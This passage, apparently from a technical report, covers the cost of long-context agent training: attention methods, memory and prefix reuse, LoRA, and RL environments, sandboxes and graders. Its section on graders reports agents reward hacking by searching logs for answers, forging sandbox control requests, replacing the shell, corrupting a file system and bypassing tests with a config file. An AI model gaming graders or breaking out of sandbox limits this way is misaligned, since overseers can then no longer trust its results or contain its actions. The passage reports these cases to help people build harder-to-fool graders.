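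DeepSeek also puts the cache at about 2% of what GQA with eight key-value heads would need, and the published settings give the same figure. Each cache entry holds 512 numbers, most of them stored in 8 bits, and takes up 576 bytes. A CSA layer stores one entry for every 4 tokens, or 144 bytes per token, plus 16 for the indexer. An HCA layer stores 4.5 bytes per token. The average is about 82 bytes per token per layer, or 2% of the 4,096 that GQA needs at 16 bits.

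The smaller cache could matter more for rollouts than the saving in FLOP. With 2% of its original cache, the example model would need about 5 GB for a million-token rollout, so a machine with eight H100s could hold over a hundred such rollouts instead of two.

### What DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed

Several layers can also share one cache, which reduces the total cache size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that shares caches throughout. The model drops HCA and uses a revised version of CSA in 38 of its 40 layers. The first two layers have only the 128-token window.

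Only four of the 38 layers create a long-range cache, and the rest reuse an earlier layer's cache. Three of the four merge each pair of tokens into one entry, and the fourth stores an entry for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. DeepSeek stores the entries in 4-bit numbers, at 356 bytes per entry including the indexer's key. The total matches the 890 bytes per token that the company reports, about a quarter of the figure for V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. The cache for a context of 1,048,576 tokens takes up less than 1 GB.

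Layers also share selections. Only eight layers run an indexer, and the other 30 reuse the latest selection. Four of the indexers scan the full context, and the other four score at most 16,384 candidates picked by an earlier layer. Every layer then reads 512 entries and its window. DeepSeek calculates that generating one token takes only a quarter more compute with a context of a million tokens than with one of 4,000.

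Another change reduces the compute needed for prefill. The upper 20 layers take their long-range cache from the output of layer 20, so most input tokens skip those layers. The model activates 8 billion parameters per token during prefill and 16 billion during generation. This suits agents, whose contexts consist mostly of tool output.

### Linear attention in Kimi K3

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a matrix of fixed size, called the state. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a version from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, updates this state with every token. In the form that *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives, with the notation slightly changed, the update is

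$$r_i = v_i - S_{i-1} D_i k_i, \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} D_i + \beta_i\, r_i k_i^{\top}$$

Here $S$ is the state, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$. The diagonal matrix $D_i$ first decays the old state, at a separate rate for each dimension of the key. The layer then subtracts the value that the decayed state returns for the new key from the new value. It writes the difference, $r_i$, to the state with strength $\beta_i$. The layer's output is the state multiplied by the query.

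Suppose an agent changes a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, and the tokens for the two numbers have the same key. If the layer only added values to the state, a later query would return a mixture of both. With KDA, if the key has length 1 and $\beta_i = 1$, querying the state with that key right after the update returns exactly the new value. Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method, uses the same rule but makes the whole state fade at a single rate.

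According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head's state is a 128 × 128 matrix, which holds as many numbers as the keys and values of 64 tokens in one ordinary head of dimension 128. At most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another in 128 dimensions. Once a state holds more keys than that, some overlap, and writing one value disturbs others. An agent therefore can't rely on the state alone to copy a long identifier exactly from something it read 100,000 tokens earlier.

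Developers therefore mix KDA with full attention. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 93 layers, of which 69 use KDA and 24 use MLA with an added output gate. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, every fourth layer and the last layer use MLA. The MLA layers' cache still grows with the context, as the developers of the serving software SGLang note. The mix therefore removes about three quarters of the cache and of the quadratic compute, and the remaining quarter grows as before.

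K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, reduces that remainder too. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it keeps the 69 KDA layers but replaces the other 24 with a gated form of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects entries with a learned indexer.

Moonshot tested the mix before K3 in a model called Kimi Linear. The technical report *Kimi Linear* describes it as the first such hybrid to outperform full attention in fair comparisons on short contexts, long contexts and reinforcement learning. That would make the hybrid both cheaper and better than full attention, but the claim is Moonshot's own.

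A paper from another team, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), has since tested one part of the design by replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.02. Scores rose by 2–6 percentage points in mathematics and by 5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This supports the separate fading rates, but it isn't evidence that KDA matches full attention, because both versions used linear attention.

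Moonshot also said that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*. This figure covers several changes, including new connections between layers, a sparser mixture of experts and better data, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from attention.

### The methods on one model

The table shows only the example model's memory use with each method at 1,048,576 tokens. It assumes the model would work equally well with each method, which nobody has tested.

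| Attention method | Cache per rollout | Cache read per new token |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 64 key-value heads | 2,062 GB | 2,062 GB |
| Full, 8 key-value heads | 258 GB | 258 GB |
| Sparse, with MiniMax's settings | 274 GB | 17 GB |
| KDA in 45 of 60 layers, full attention in 15 | 65 GB | 65 GB |
| Compressed, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's settings | 5 GB | 0.7 GB |

Compression gives a much smaller cache than the other methods, partly because it uses 8-bit storage and a single vector as both key and value. Other methods could adopt both techniques. The sparse-attention cache is slightly larger than the full-attention cache because it also holds keys for the index branch.

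The choice of attention method matters much less for short tasks. For the average bug fix, at 48,400 tokens, attention would take up 44% of the example model's compute, and the cache would need 12 GB. Full attention with eight key-value heads is reasonable at that length because it avoids selection errors and runs on standard software. At several hundred thousand tokens, full attention needs so much compute and memory that a sparse or compressed model is probably worth the added risk.

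### Missed details and how to test for them

A sparse layer can't use what its indexer fails to select. At the end of the 64-turn bug fix, at about 75,000 tokens, a CSA layer in DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have about 18,750 entries to choose from and would select only the top 1,024. If the definition of a function that the agent read at turn 8 ranks 1,025th, that layer can't use it. Other CSA layers select separately and may still include it, and the HCA layers hold a less detailed version.

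Sharing selections, as V4.1-Flash does, makes such errors more damaging. In the lower half of the network, six layers share each selection, so a miss affects all six. In the upper half, no later selection can include an entry that is missing from the 16,384 candidates. The developers acknowledge that selection errors might degrade the model in untested cases, though their own evaluations found no systematic decline.

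*SPLA* (Wang, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing block methods often select the wrong blocks and lose context by discarding the rest. Its method instead compresses the unselected blocks into a fixed-size state, similar to that of linear attention. When used in continued pre-training, the method outperformed full attention on long-context tests such as RULER.

Retrieval tests at increasing lengths are the most direct check. On MRCR, a retrieval test from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V4's results stay stable up to 128,000 tokens and then visibly decline. DeepSeek ran this test at one million tokens, along with CorpusQA, which it considers closer to real use:

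| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |

The two DeepSeek rows use the same model and attention method, yet reasoning nearly doubles both scores. A score alone therefore can't show whether the attention method hurts performance. Comparisons between model generations are also hard to interpret. On LongBench-V2, a long-context test, the base version of V4.1-Flash scored 45.2 and that of V4-Pro 51.5. The gap could come from V4.1-Flash's smaller cache, but V4-Pro also has at least three times as many active parameters.

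A fairer test trains two models on the same data and changes only the attention. Lai and colleagues did this with a 109-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch on up to 3 trillion tokens, and the sparse version matched GQA on their benchmarks. Such a comparison is stronger evidence than a leaderboard score. Buyers of a finished model can rarely repeat it, but they can plant a detail early in a long agent task and check whether the agent still uses it correctly hundreds of turns later.

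### Software that needs rewriting

An attention method that needs fewer FLOPs saves money only if the software can run it efficiently. In MiniMax's method, nearly every token selects the first block of the context, so a simple division of work between processor units would overload one of them. Lai and colleagues had to split blocks that many tokens select across many units. They also wrote their own routine for picking the 16 best blocks, and it ran up to 5.1 times as fast as PyTorch's standard one.

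Cache software also needs to change, because PagedAttention, a widely used system, stores the cache in equal-sized pages, while DeepSeek-V4's layers produce entries at different rates. DeepSeek built a new layout in which a block can cover 128 tokens, with 32 entries for each CSA layer and one for each HCA layer. A separate store holds the window of recent tokens and any tokens still waiting to be merged.

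The window is especially awkward for agents because the system has to save or rebuild it whenever a rollout pauses for a tool. For V4, it took up nearly half of the stored cache in DeepSeek's service. Rebuilding it exactly requires reprocessing 128 tokens for every layer of the model. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek reprocesses only the last 128 tokens in total. The result is approximate, but DeepSeek says the effect on quality is negligible.

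KDA makes it harder to branch rollouts from an earlier point in the context. An ordinary cache keeps the entries for every earlier point, so several rollouts can branch from any of them. KDA overwrites its state in place, so the software must save a copy at each point where rollouts may later branch. A group of rollouts that starts from the same bug report needs only one copy, but branching from the middle of attempts requires many more.

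## Training on long sequences

A model has to train on long sequences to use a long context well, but most of its training can use shorter ones. Teams can also cut the memory each long sequence needs and avoid processing the same text repeatedly.

### Starting short

The table applies the example model's cost formula to the four lengths in DeepSeek-V4's schedule. The last column assumes the model switches to MiniMax's sparse attention at 65,536 tokens, the length at which DeepSeek introduced its own.

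| Sequence length (tokens) | Relative cost per token, full attention | Relative cost per token, sparse from 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 65,536 | 1.9 | 1.06 |
| 1,048,576 | 17 | 2.0 |

Suppose the model uses full attention throughout and trains on 90% of its tokens at a length of 4,096, then 6%, 3% and 1% at the three longer lengths. This schedule takes only 20% more compute than training on all the tokens at 4,096. Training at a million tokens from the start would take 14 times as much compute as this schedule.

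DeepSeek's own split was probably very different. *DeepSeek-V4* gives no token counts for each length, but V4-Flash used dense attention (attention without selection) for its first trillion tokens and switched to sparse attention at the 64,000 stage. If the switch came right after that trillion, about 31 of the 32 trillion training tokens came in sequences of 64,000 or more. Sparse attention keeps the added cost of such a split small. If the example model trained on 3% of its tokens at 4,096, 96% at 65,536 and 1% at 1,048,576, the total cost would be 7% more than at 4,096 throughout. With full attention, it would be about twice as much. DeepSeek also packs several documents into one sequence and masks attention between them, so a long training sequence may contain only short documents.

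There is little reason to start training with sparse attention. At 4,096 tokens, a CSA layer in V4-Pro would select every entry, so selection would save no computation. An untrained indexer would also choose entries more or less at random. DeepSeek trains the indexer in a short separate stage before the rest of the model relies on it. V4-Pro trained with dense attention for longer than V4-Flash did.

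Teams that start from an open-weight model inherit its context window, but they still choose a sequence length for agent training. A very short length lowers the cost of training but tends to produce a worse agent. *TimeWarp* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter web agent at several lengths and got the best results at 64,000 tokens and generally worse results at 4,000. The difference was largest on tasks that involved several websites. In reinforcement learning, a limit that is too short can ruin a training run. Tan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play Tic-Tac-Toe with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Its responses grew until they reached the limit at step 13, and performance collapsed after step 15 because the model was learning from attempts that had been cut off.

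### Fitting a long sequence into memory

The backward pass needs activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. On long sequences, they take up far more memory than the weights. Suppose each layer of the example model produces 15 vectors of 8,192 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, the activations for 131,072 tokens take up 1.9 TB, while the weights take up 60 GB.

A simple implementation of attention would need even more. A table of the weights between all pairs of tokens would take up 34 GB for one head, or 2.2 TB for the 64 heads of a single layer. Current software avoids this by computing attention in blocks. For each query it keeps the largest score so far, $m$, a sum of exponentials, $\ell$, and a weighted sum of values, $o$. When it reaches a block with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$, it updates them:

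$$m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j), \quad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \quad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

After the last block, $o/\ell$ is the same output as before, apart from rounding. The backward pass has to compute the scores again, which adds about a sixth to the training compute for attention, but memory grows in proportion to length instead of its square. Tan and colleagues' memory figures for a 70-billion-parameter model nearly quadruple when the length doubles. They probably describe software that stores the whole table, so they are a poor guide for a current budget.

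Activation recomputation reduces the 1.9 TB to about 161 GB. The trainer stores only the input to each layer, which takes 129 GB in the example, and recomputes the other activations one layer at a time during the backward pass. The layer in progress needs another 32 GB. Recomputing them requires at most one extra forward pass.

Trainers can reduce this extra computation by recomputing only the results that take little compute and storing the rest. In DeepSeek's software, developers mark individual intermediate results, and the system finds the smallest calculation needed to restore each one. When memory is short, full recomputation may be the only option. In *PrefixFlow*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on GPUs with 96 GiB of memory. In one test with eight rollouts at a time, full recomputation needed 91 GiB, and they estimated that storing the results that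 take the most compute would have needed 116 GiB.

The example sequence still needs 161 GB, twice the memory of an H100. Context parallelism splits the sequence across several GPUs. With eight GPUs, each holds about 20 GB of activations. The feed-forward layers need no change because they process each token separately. For attention, the GPUs must exchange keys and values, either by passing blocks around a ring or by regrouping the data so that each GPU has all the tokens for some of the heads.

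Splitting a sequence into equal stretches, one per GPU, gives the GPUs unequal work because later tokens have more to attend to. With eight GPUs, the last handles 15 times as many token pairs as the first. Giving each GPU one early and one late piece evens this out. Communication is harder to eliminate. In a test by Li and colleagues on 16 GPUs, one phase of training took 332 seconds, including 44 seconds spent waiting for keys and values from other GPUs. Fetching the next layer's data in advance cut the wait to 14 seconds.

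Compressed attention merges each group of tokens into one entry, but a group may be split between two GPUs. DeepSeek therefore has each GPU send its last few uncompressed entries to its neighbour before compression. The GPUs then exchange only the compressed entries, which are much smaller.

### Processing shared beginnings once

Rollouts of the same task start with the same instructions, and some training methods make them share much more. Suppose four rollouts of 48,000 tokens each share their first 20,000 tokens. They then split into two pairs, and each pair shares another 10,000 tokens before its two rollouts separate. An ordinary trainer processes every rollout in full, which takes 4 × 48,000 = 192,000 tokens. A trainer that treats the rollouts as a tree processes each shared stretch only once, which takes 20,000 + 2 × 10,000 + 4 × 18,000 = 112,000 tokens.

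The forward pass is easy to share, because earlier tokens never depend on later ones. The backward pass is less obvious, since each continuation sends different gradients back to the shared part. But that part's backward pass $B$ is linear in the gradients $U_i$ it receives from the $N$ continuations:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} B(U_i) = B\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} U_i\Big)$$

The trainer can therefore add up the gradients and run the backward pass for the shared beginning, or prefix, once. Li and colleagues organise the whole update this way and call the method schedule-level prefix reuse. They first process the prefix and store its keys and values. They then train on the continuations in ordinary small batches while the gradients accumulate, and finally run the prefix's backward pass. Until then, most of the prefix's activations can move to ordinary computer memory. In one test, this raised the longest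 trainable sequence from 17,920 to 29,696 tokens.

If the prefix accounts for a share $p$ of the cost of one sequence and overhead is negligible, the speed-up is

$$\frac{N}{p + N(1-p)}$$

Processing a shared prefix only once for eight rollouts cuts the cost by a factor of 3.3 if the prefix accounts for 80% of it. In the average bug fix, the instructions are only 9% of the final context, so sharing them across eight ordinary rollouts would save at most 9%.

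Li and colleagues measured their largest gain on questions with long reference texts. They trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on eight H20 GPUs, with two questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. The prefix made up about 95% of each sequence. Updates became 6.1 times as fast and the whole run became 1.9 times as fast, with similar rewards. When the prefix made up only 17% of the sequence, updates were 1.17 times as fast, even with 128 rollouts per group. In the programming-agent records they examined, the prefix made up a median of 12.8% of the sequence.

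Programming agents gain more when the trainer creates more overlap between training examples. In tree-structured sampling, several attempts continue from the same intermediate point. In step-wise sampling, each turn becomes a separate training example that includes everything before it, so the trainer can reward turns separately. For a trajectory of 64 equal turns, these examples contain 32.5 times as many tokens as the trajectory itself, by the same arithmetic as rereading the context at every turn without a cache.

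*psRL* (Yu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that updates took 19–32% of the time across four kinds of agent with ordinary sampling. With tree-structured or step-wise sampling, their share rose to as much as 40–58%. These two methods made the total time 1.8 to 2.5 times as long for an industrial network-management agent, although step-wise training also reached nearly 1.8 times the final reward. Prefix sharing made updates up to 5.2 times as fast and whole iterations up to 2.1 times as fast.

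Meng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *HARTS*, report still larger gains on SWE-bench tasks:

| Model | GPUs | Sampling | Update speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3.0-tiny, 7.9 billion parameters | 8 | Tree with step-wise examples | 4.77× |
| Ling-3.0-flash, 124 billion parameters | 32 | Tree with step-wise examples | 8.36× |
| Ling-3.0-flash | 64 | Tree with step-wise examples | 8.33× |
| Ling-3.0-flash | 32 | Step-wise | 10.29× |
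| Ling-3.0-flash | 64 | Step-wise | 10.45× |

These figures exclude rollouts, and the baseline processes every overlapping example from scratch. If updates take 58% of a run, the top of the range that Yu and colleagues found, making them ten times as fast makes the whole run 2.1 times as fast. A trainer could also avoid some of the duplication without a tree. When each example extends the previous one, it could process the full trajectory once and give every turn its own advantage. Prefix sharing is most useful when attempts branch, and it does little for a team that samples independent rollouts.

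### Why linear attention complicates sharing

In a linear-attention layer such as KDA, a branch needs the state at the fork. But efficient software processes tokens in fixed-length chunks, so a branch can normally start only from a state at a chunk boundary. With chunks of 64 tokens and a fork after token 1,000, the last usable state is at token 960. HARTS starts there and repeats only the state updates for the next 40 tokens.

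Saving the state at exactly token 1,000 would avoid the replay, but it would shift every later chunk boundary and change the rounding. When Meng and colleagues tested this, the model's output probabilities deviated from the baseline after four or five handovers, and the deviation was 32–36% larger than when they reran the baseline itself.

A branch also can't be processed until the state it starts from has been computed, which can break the work into many small calls that use a GPU inefficiently. HARTS groups independent branches into as few calls as possible. On the smaller model, this grouping doubled update throughput compared with processing one segment of the tree at a time.

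### KLong: trajectories longer than the window

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce machine-learning papers, which can take more than 12 hours per attempt. They collected thousands of trajectories from a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and filtered them by quality. Many were too long for the context window, so the team cut them into overlapping pieces. Each piece starts with the task description and the agent's reading of the paper, followed by a stretch of later work.

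Suppose a trajectory has 500,000 tokens, the window holds 131,072, the fixed opening takes up 20,000 and neighbouring pieces overlap by 10,000. Five pieces then cover the trajectory, with 620,000 tokens in total, including repeated text. Training the example model on them would cost 41% as much as training on the whole trajectory and need about a quarter of the activation memory. However, the model trains on each piece without seeing the text dropped from it. If a test result at turn 50 explains a decision at turn 500, the model may learn the decision without the reason for it.

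Reinforcement learning followed in three stages, with time limits of two, four and six hours. When time ran out, another model graded the code written so far against a list of criteria. The trainer cut these rollouts into pieces too, and compared each piece's reward with the average over all pieces from the same task. A rollout with more pieces therefore had more weight in that average.

On PaperBench, a test of reproducing 20 papers, the scores rose at each stage:

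| Training | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning only | 38.63 |
| Plus split trajectories | 55.92 |
| Plus RL with a 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Plus RL with a 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| Plus RL with a 6-hour limit | 62.59 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 69.75 |

The largest gain came from the split trajectories, but these were also the model's first examples of this kind of work, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting and how much from the new data. The agent also became more expensive to run, since the average attempt after this stage took 733 turns and 8.9 hours, up from 115 turns and 1.5 hours.

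The evidence for wider benefits is weak. After reinforcement learning, the number of solved tasks rose from 304 to 314 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 out of 48 on Terminal-Bench Hard, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on the security test SEC-bench. Each of these differences could be due to chance.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the model uses

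$$W' = W + AB$$

where $A$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and a rank of 16, the addition has 262,144 parameters instead of 67 million, or 0.4%.

Training only the added parameters mainly saves memory, because the trainer needs gradients and optimiser data only for those parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory needed for a 70-billion-parameter model at 145 GB, compared with at least 560 GB for full fine-tuning. The unchanged weights take up 140 GB of the 145 GB.

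LoRA saves much less compute. The forward pass still uses every weight, and gradients still pass back through every layer. LoRA skips only the computation of gradients for the unchanged weights, which is a third of the $6Nn$ term, and it saves nothing on attention. For the example model, an update would take 31% less compute at 4,096 tokens but only 11% less at 131,072. Since updates account for a third of the example's GPU-hours, LoRA would cut the cost of the whole run by less than 4%. The KV cache and most activations also stay the same size, so a small team using LoRA can still run out of memory on long trajectories.

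Whether LoRA matches full training depends on what the model has to learn. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports comparable results in reinforcement learning even at very low ranks. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning needs little capacity, which is plausible because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout. *SRPO* (2026) found that rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap is about half a problem.

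Results comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning for agents are mixed. In *TimeWarp*, LoRA was clearly worse for web agents at every rank tested, partly because the agents stopped too early with wrong results. *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) found the two methods comparable on the agent's own task, but the model could still answer ordinary questions about images only if it was trained with LoRA. This fits the measurements in *What Broke & Why* (2026), where LoRA changed the weights about seven times less than full fine-tuning and left the input and output layers unchanged.

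A bad LoRA result may also come from poor settings, because LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning, according to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026). For a team with little GPU memory, LoRA is a reasonable first choice for reinforcement learning, but a riskier one for supervised fine-tuning on long trajectories, which has to teach the model much more. A sensible precaution before a large run is to compare LoRA and full fine-tuning briefly on a smaller model, trying several learning rates for each.

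## Building and running the environments in which agents practise

The $293,000 estimate for the example run covers only GPUs. The run also needs tasks, a separate copy of the software for every rollout, and a way to score the results. Buying the tasks can cost many times as much as the GPUs, while running the copies usually costs far less.

### What an environment consists of

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for an Epoch AI newsletter. Barber and Denain define an environment as the set of actions the model can take plus the software those actions affect, and a task as a prompt with a grader. The grader is usually a program, such as a test suite, or a language model that scores the result against written criteria.

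A code project takes fairly little work to set up, so a coding environment often holds only one task. A copy of a spreadsheet program takes much more work, but it can support hundreds of tasks.

The software has to start each attempt in the same state, or the rewards within a group would not be comparable. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes copies of web applications whose database resets between attempts. The system compares the database before and after each attempt, and a language model judges whether the changed rows are the ones the task called for. An agent therefore can't earn a reward just by claiming that it placed an order.

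### Prices and buyers

Barber and Denain collected these prices, except for the first, which comes from Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200–2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
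| Supply contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

Several interviewees agreed on the range for ordinary tasks, but the $300,000 figure comes from only one person. Most of these deals are private, so the table is a rough guide.

The main buyers are the large AI companies. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of cloned websites, which it can reuse for future models. These would cost $2 million per hundred. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers, and that OpenAI uses fewer but spends more on data overall. Labs also build environments themselves, which avoids paying suppliers' margins and keeps the labs' training priorities secret.

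In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This is the largest figure in circulation, but the report doesn't show that Anthropic spent the money. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion figure with a projected $19 billion or so for OpenAI's research compute in 2026.

Interviewees saw quality control as the main limit on growth. One founder said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and a lab researcher worried about contractors who let language models do the work. Tasks also need to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to solve a task in at least 2–3% of attempts. In the example run's groups of eight attempts, a 2% pass rate would leave 85% of groups with no successes and therefore no learning signal. At a 30% pass rate, about 94% of groups would contain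 both successes and failures.

### How much a task is worth

The example run draws 64 tasks for each of 1,000 updates, or 64,000 in total. At $200–2,000 per task, buying a new one for every draw would cost $12.8 million to $128 million. Using each task ten times would reduce this to between $1.3 million and $12.8 million, which is still at least four times the GPU bill.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that such prices can make sense. They assume 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, which gives $480 per training run. Five runs on the task would use $2,400 of compute, and a lab that saves money with a poor $100 task wastes most of that. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments for AI labs, so it benefits if labs accept this argument. The $15 is the retail price of xAI's Grok 4, a reasonable measure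 for a company that could sell the compute to customers, but too high for a team that rents GPUs.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, jsd estimated that a hard software task uses $10 to $1,000 of compute, based on $0.10 to $1 per rollout. The example run cost $0.57 per rollout, including the weight updates, which is within jsd's per-rollout range. Each use of a task takes eight rollouts and costs $4.58, so a task used ten times needs about $46 of compute. If spending on tasks should be similar to spending on compute, it is worth paying tens of dollars per task for this run, well below the market price.

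Public code is a cheaper source of tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe how an automated pipeline called SWE-rebench turned 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, into 21,336 tasks. A language model writes the installation instructions, and the pipeline runs the project's tests. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the known fix, all the failing tests pass afterwards, and the fix breaks no other tests. Fewer than 5% of the pull requests became tasks, but that is enough for the example run, which uses each task three times. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

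### The bill for sandboxes

Each rollout runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. With 64 turns per rollout and 5 seconds per tool call, the tool calls in the example run's 512,000 rollouts take about 45,500 hours. But the sandbox must also stay open while the model writes its next action. Yan and colleagues at Amazon found that this wait took up 74–91% of the time a sandbox was open. If tool calls take up the rest, the example run needs between 175,000 and 506,000 sandbox-hours.

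The table gives the cost for sandboxes with two processor cores and 8 GB of memory. The first price uses the Nebius rates quoted earlier. The second uses Amazon's list price of $4.752 per hour for a machine with 96 cores and 192 GB of memory, split among sandboxes in proportion to their memory.

| Time counted | Sandbox-hours | At $0.066 per hour | At $0.198 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 45,500 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
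| Model takes 74% of the time | 175,000 | $11,600 | $34,700 |
| Model takes 91% of the time | 506,000 | $33,400 | $100,100 |

At the Nebius rates, sandboxes would add 4–11% to the GPU bill, including waiting time. Yan and colleagues estimate only 1.7–4.0% for their own runs, partly because they assume newer GPUs at a list price of about $20 an hour. Sandboxes would probably make up a larger share for a team with cheap GPUs. Grading needs a second sandbox for each rollout, which would raise these figures somewhat. GPUs that sit idle during tool calls are a separate cost.

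Keeping sandboxes ready in advance can be expensive. In the Amazon tests, it cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 but raised total reserved processor time to about 2.5 times the original amount. The tests didn't establish that training ran faster after the first step. Reserving less may be a better way to save money, since sandboxes sampled from the same system used on average only 10.5% of the processor time and 1.9% of the memory they had requested.

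### DeepSeek's sandbox platform

DeepSeek does this on a large scale. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe a platform in which one unit of about 160 machines creates some 3 million sandboxes a day and runs up to 380,000 at once. The example run's rollouts would need about a sixth of one day's output. The company designed the platform around seven needs:

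| Need | Example or measurement | DeepSeek's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden demand | One job can request 32,000 sandboxes | Sample a few machines at random and choose the least busy |
| High density | About 90% of sandboxes average 5% or less of the processor time they request | Put up to 3,200 containers on one machine |
| Long-lived state | Containers have a median life of 17.4 minutes, and 1% last over three hours | Share memory and reclaim what is unused |
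| Varied tasks | Short scripts, code projects, Android phones | Offer four kinds of sandbox |
| Many different files | Over 130 TB in use in one week | Load data only when a sandbox reads it |
| Untrusted agents | Agents can damage files or use up storage | Restrict access to files and networks |
| Interruptions | Other jobs can take the GPUs during a rollout | Keep the agent's state outside the GPU job |

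The four kinds of sandbox differ in speed and isolation. Short scripts run in containers that are already open. Most coding tasks get their own container, which starts quickly but shares the operating system's core, or kernel, with other containers. Security tasks use small virtual machines with separate kernels, and Android and graphics tasks use full ones.

Loading files on demand saves time because a task uses few of the files in its environment. In DeepSeek's sample, the software packages took up 4–12 GB each, but tasks read only 4–13% of the data. When 8,192 containers started together, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes with on-demand loading, compared with more than 60 minutes when every machine first downloaded the full packages.

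A machine running 3,200 containers has about half a gigabyte of memory for each on average, compared with the 8 GB that Amazon usually reserved. Packing containers this densely could greatly reduce the costs in the previous table, but it also makes failures more damaging. One agent at DeepSeek crashed a kernel just by searching every file from the root directory.

### Graders that are hard to fool

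Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. In coding tasks, for example, the agent may search the project's history for a later version that already contains the fix. Interviewees said resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving this takes many rounds of checking.

The agents at DeepSeek tried to get around the intended task in several ways. They searched log files for leftover answers, sent forged user requests to the sandbox's control software, and tried to replace the program that runs shell commands. After DeepSeek restricted access to files, one agent used an obscure system function to try to swap a protected file's contents into another file. The attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Other agents downloaded newer releases of a package to find the feature they were supposed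 to write. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking the final output alone can't reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended.

Restrictions can themselves cause grading errors. Yan and colleagues ran the known correct fixes for 500 SWE-bench tasks under different conditions, and the verdict changed for 15 of them. Eleven of those changed when they blocked internet access, an obvious way to stop agents from looking up answers. A team should therefore test its graders under the same restrictions it will use in training.

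Before training, Amazon's system checks that each task's known fix passes and that an empty submission fails. This takes 0.06–0.14 sandbox-hours per task, which costs less than three cents at the higher price above. The check caught two tasks that an agent could have passed by doing nothing, but it can't reveal loopholes that an agent must act to exploit. An earlier agent at Amazon had bypassed the tests by adding a configuration file for the testing tool, so the trainer now leaves such files out of submissions.

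### Tasks that are hard to repeat

The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that a domain needs both checkable results and to be "grindable" for training. Grindable means that many agents can attempt the same task in parallel, each with an identical copy that can be reset. Coding meets both conditions. Computer use is easy to check, for example by whether an order went through, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising the same checkout. The essay considers this an underrated reason for slow progress in computer use, alongside a shortage of visual training data and the amount of context video takes up.

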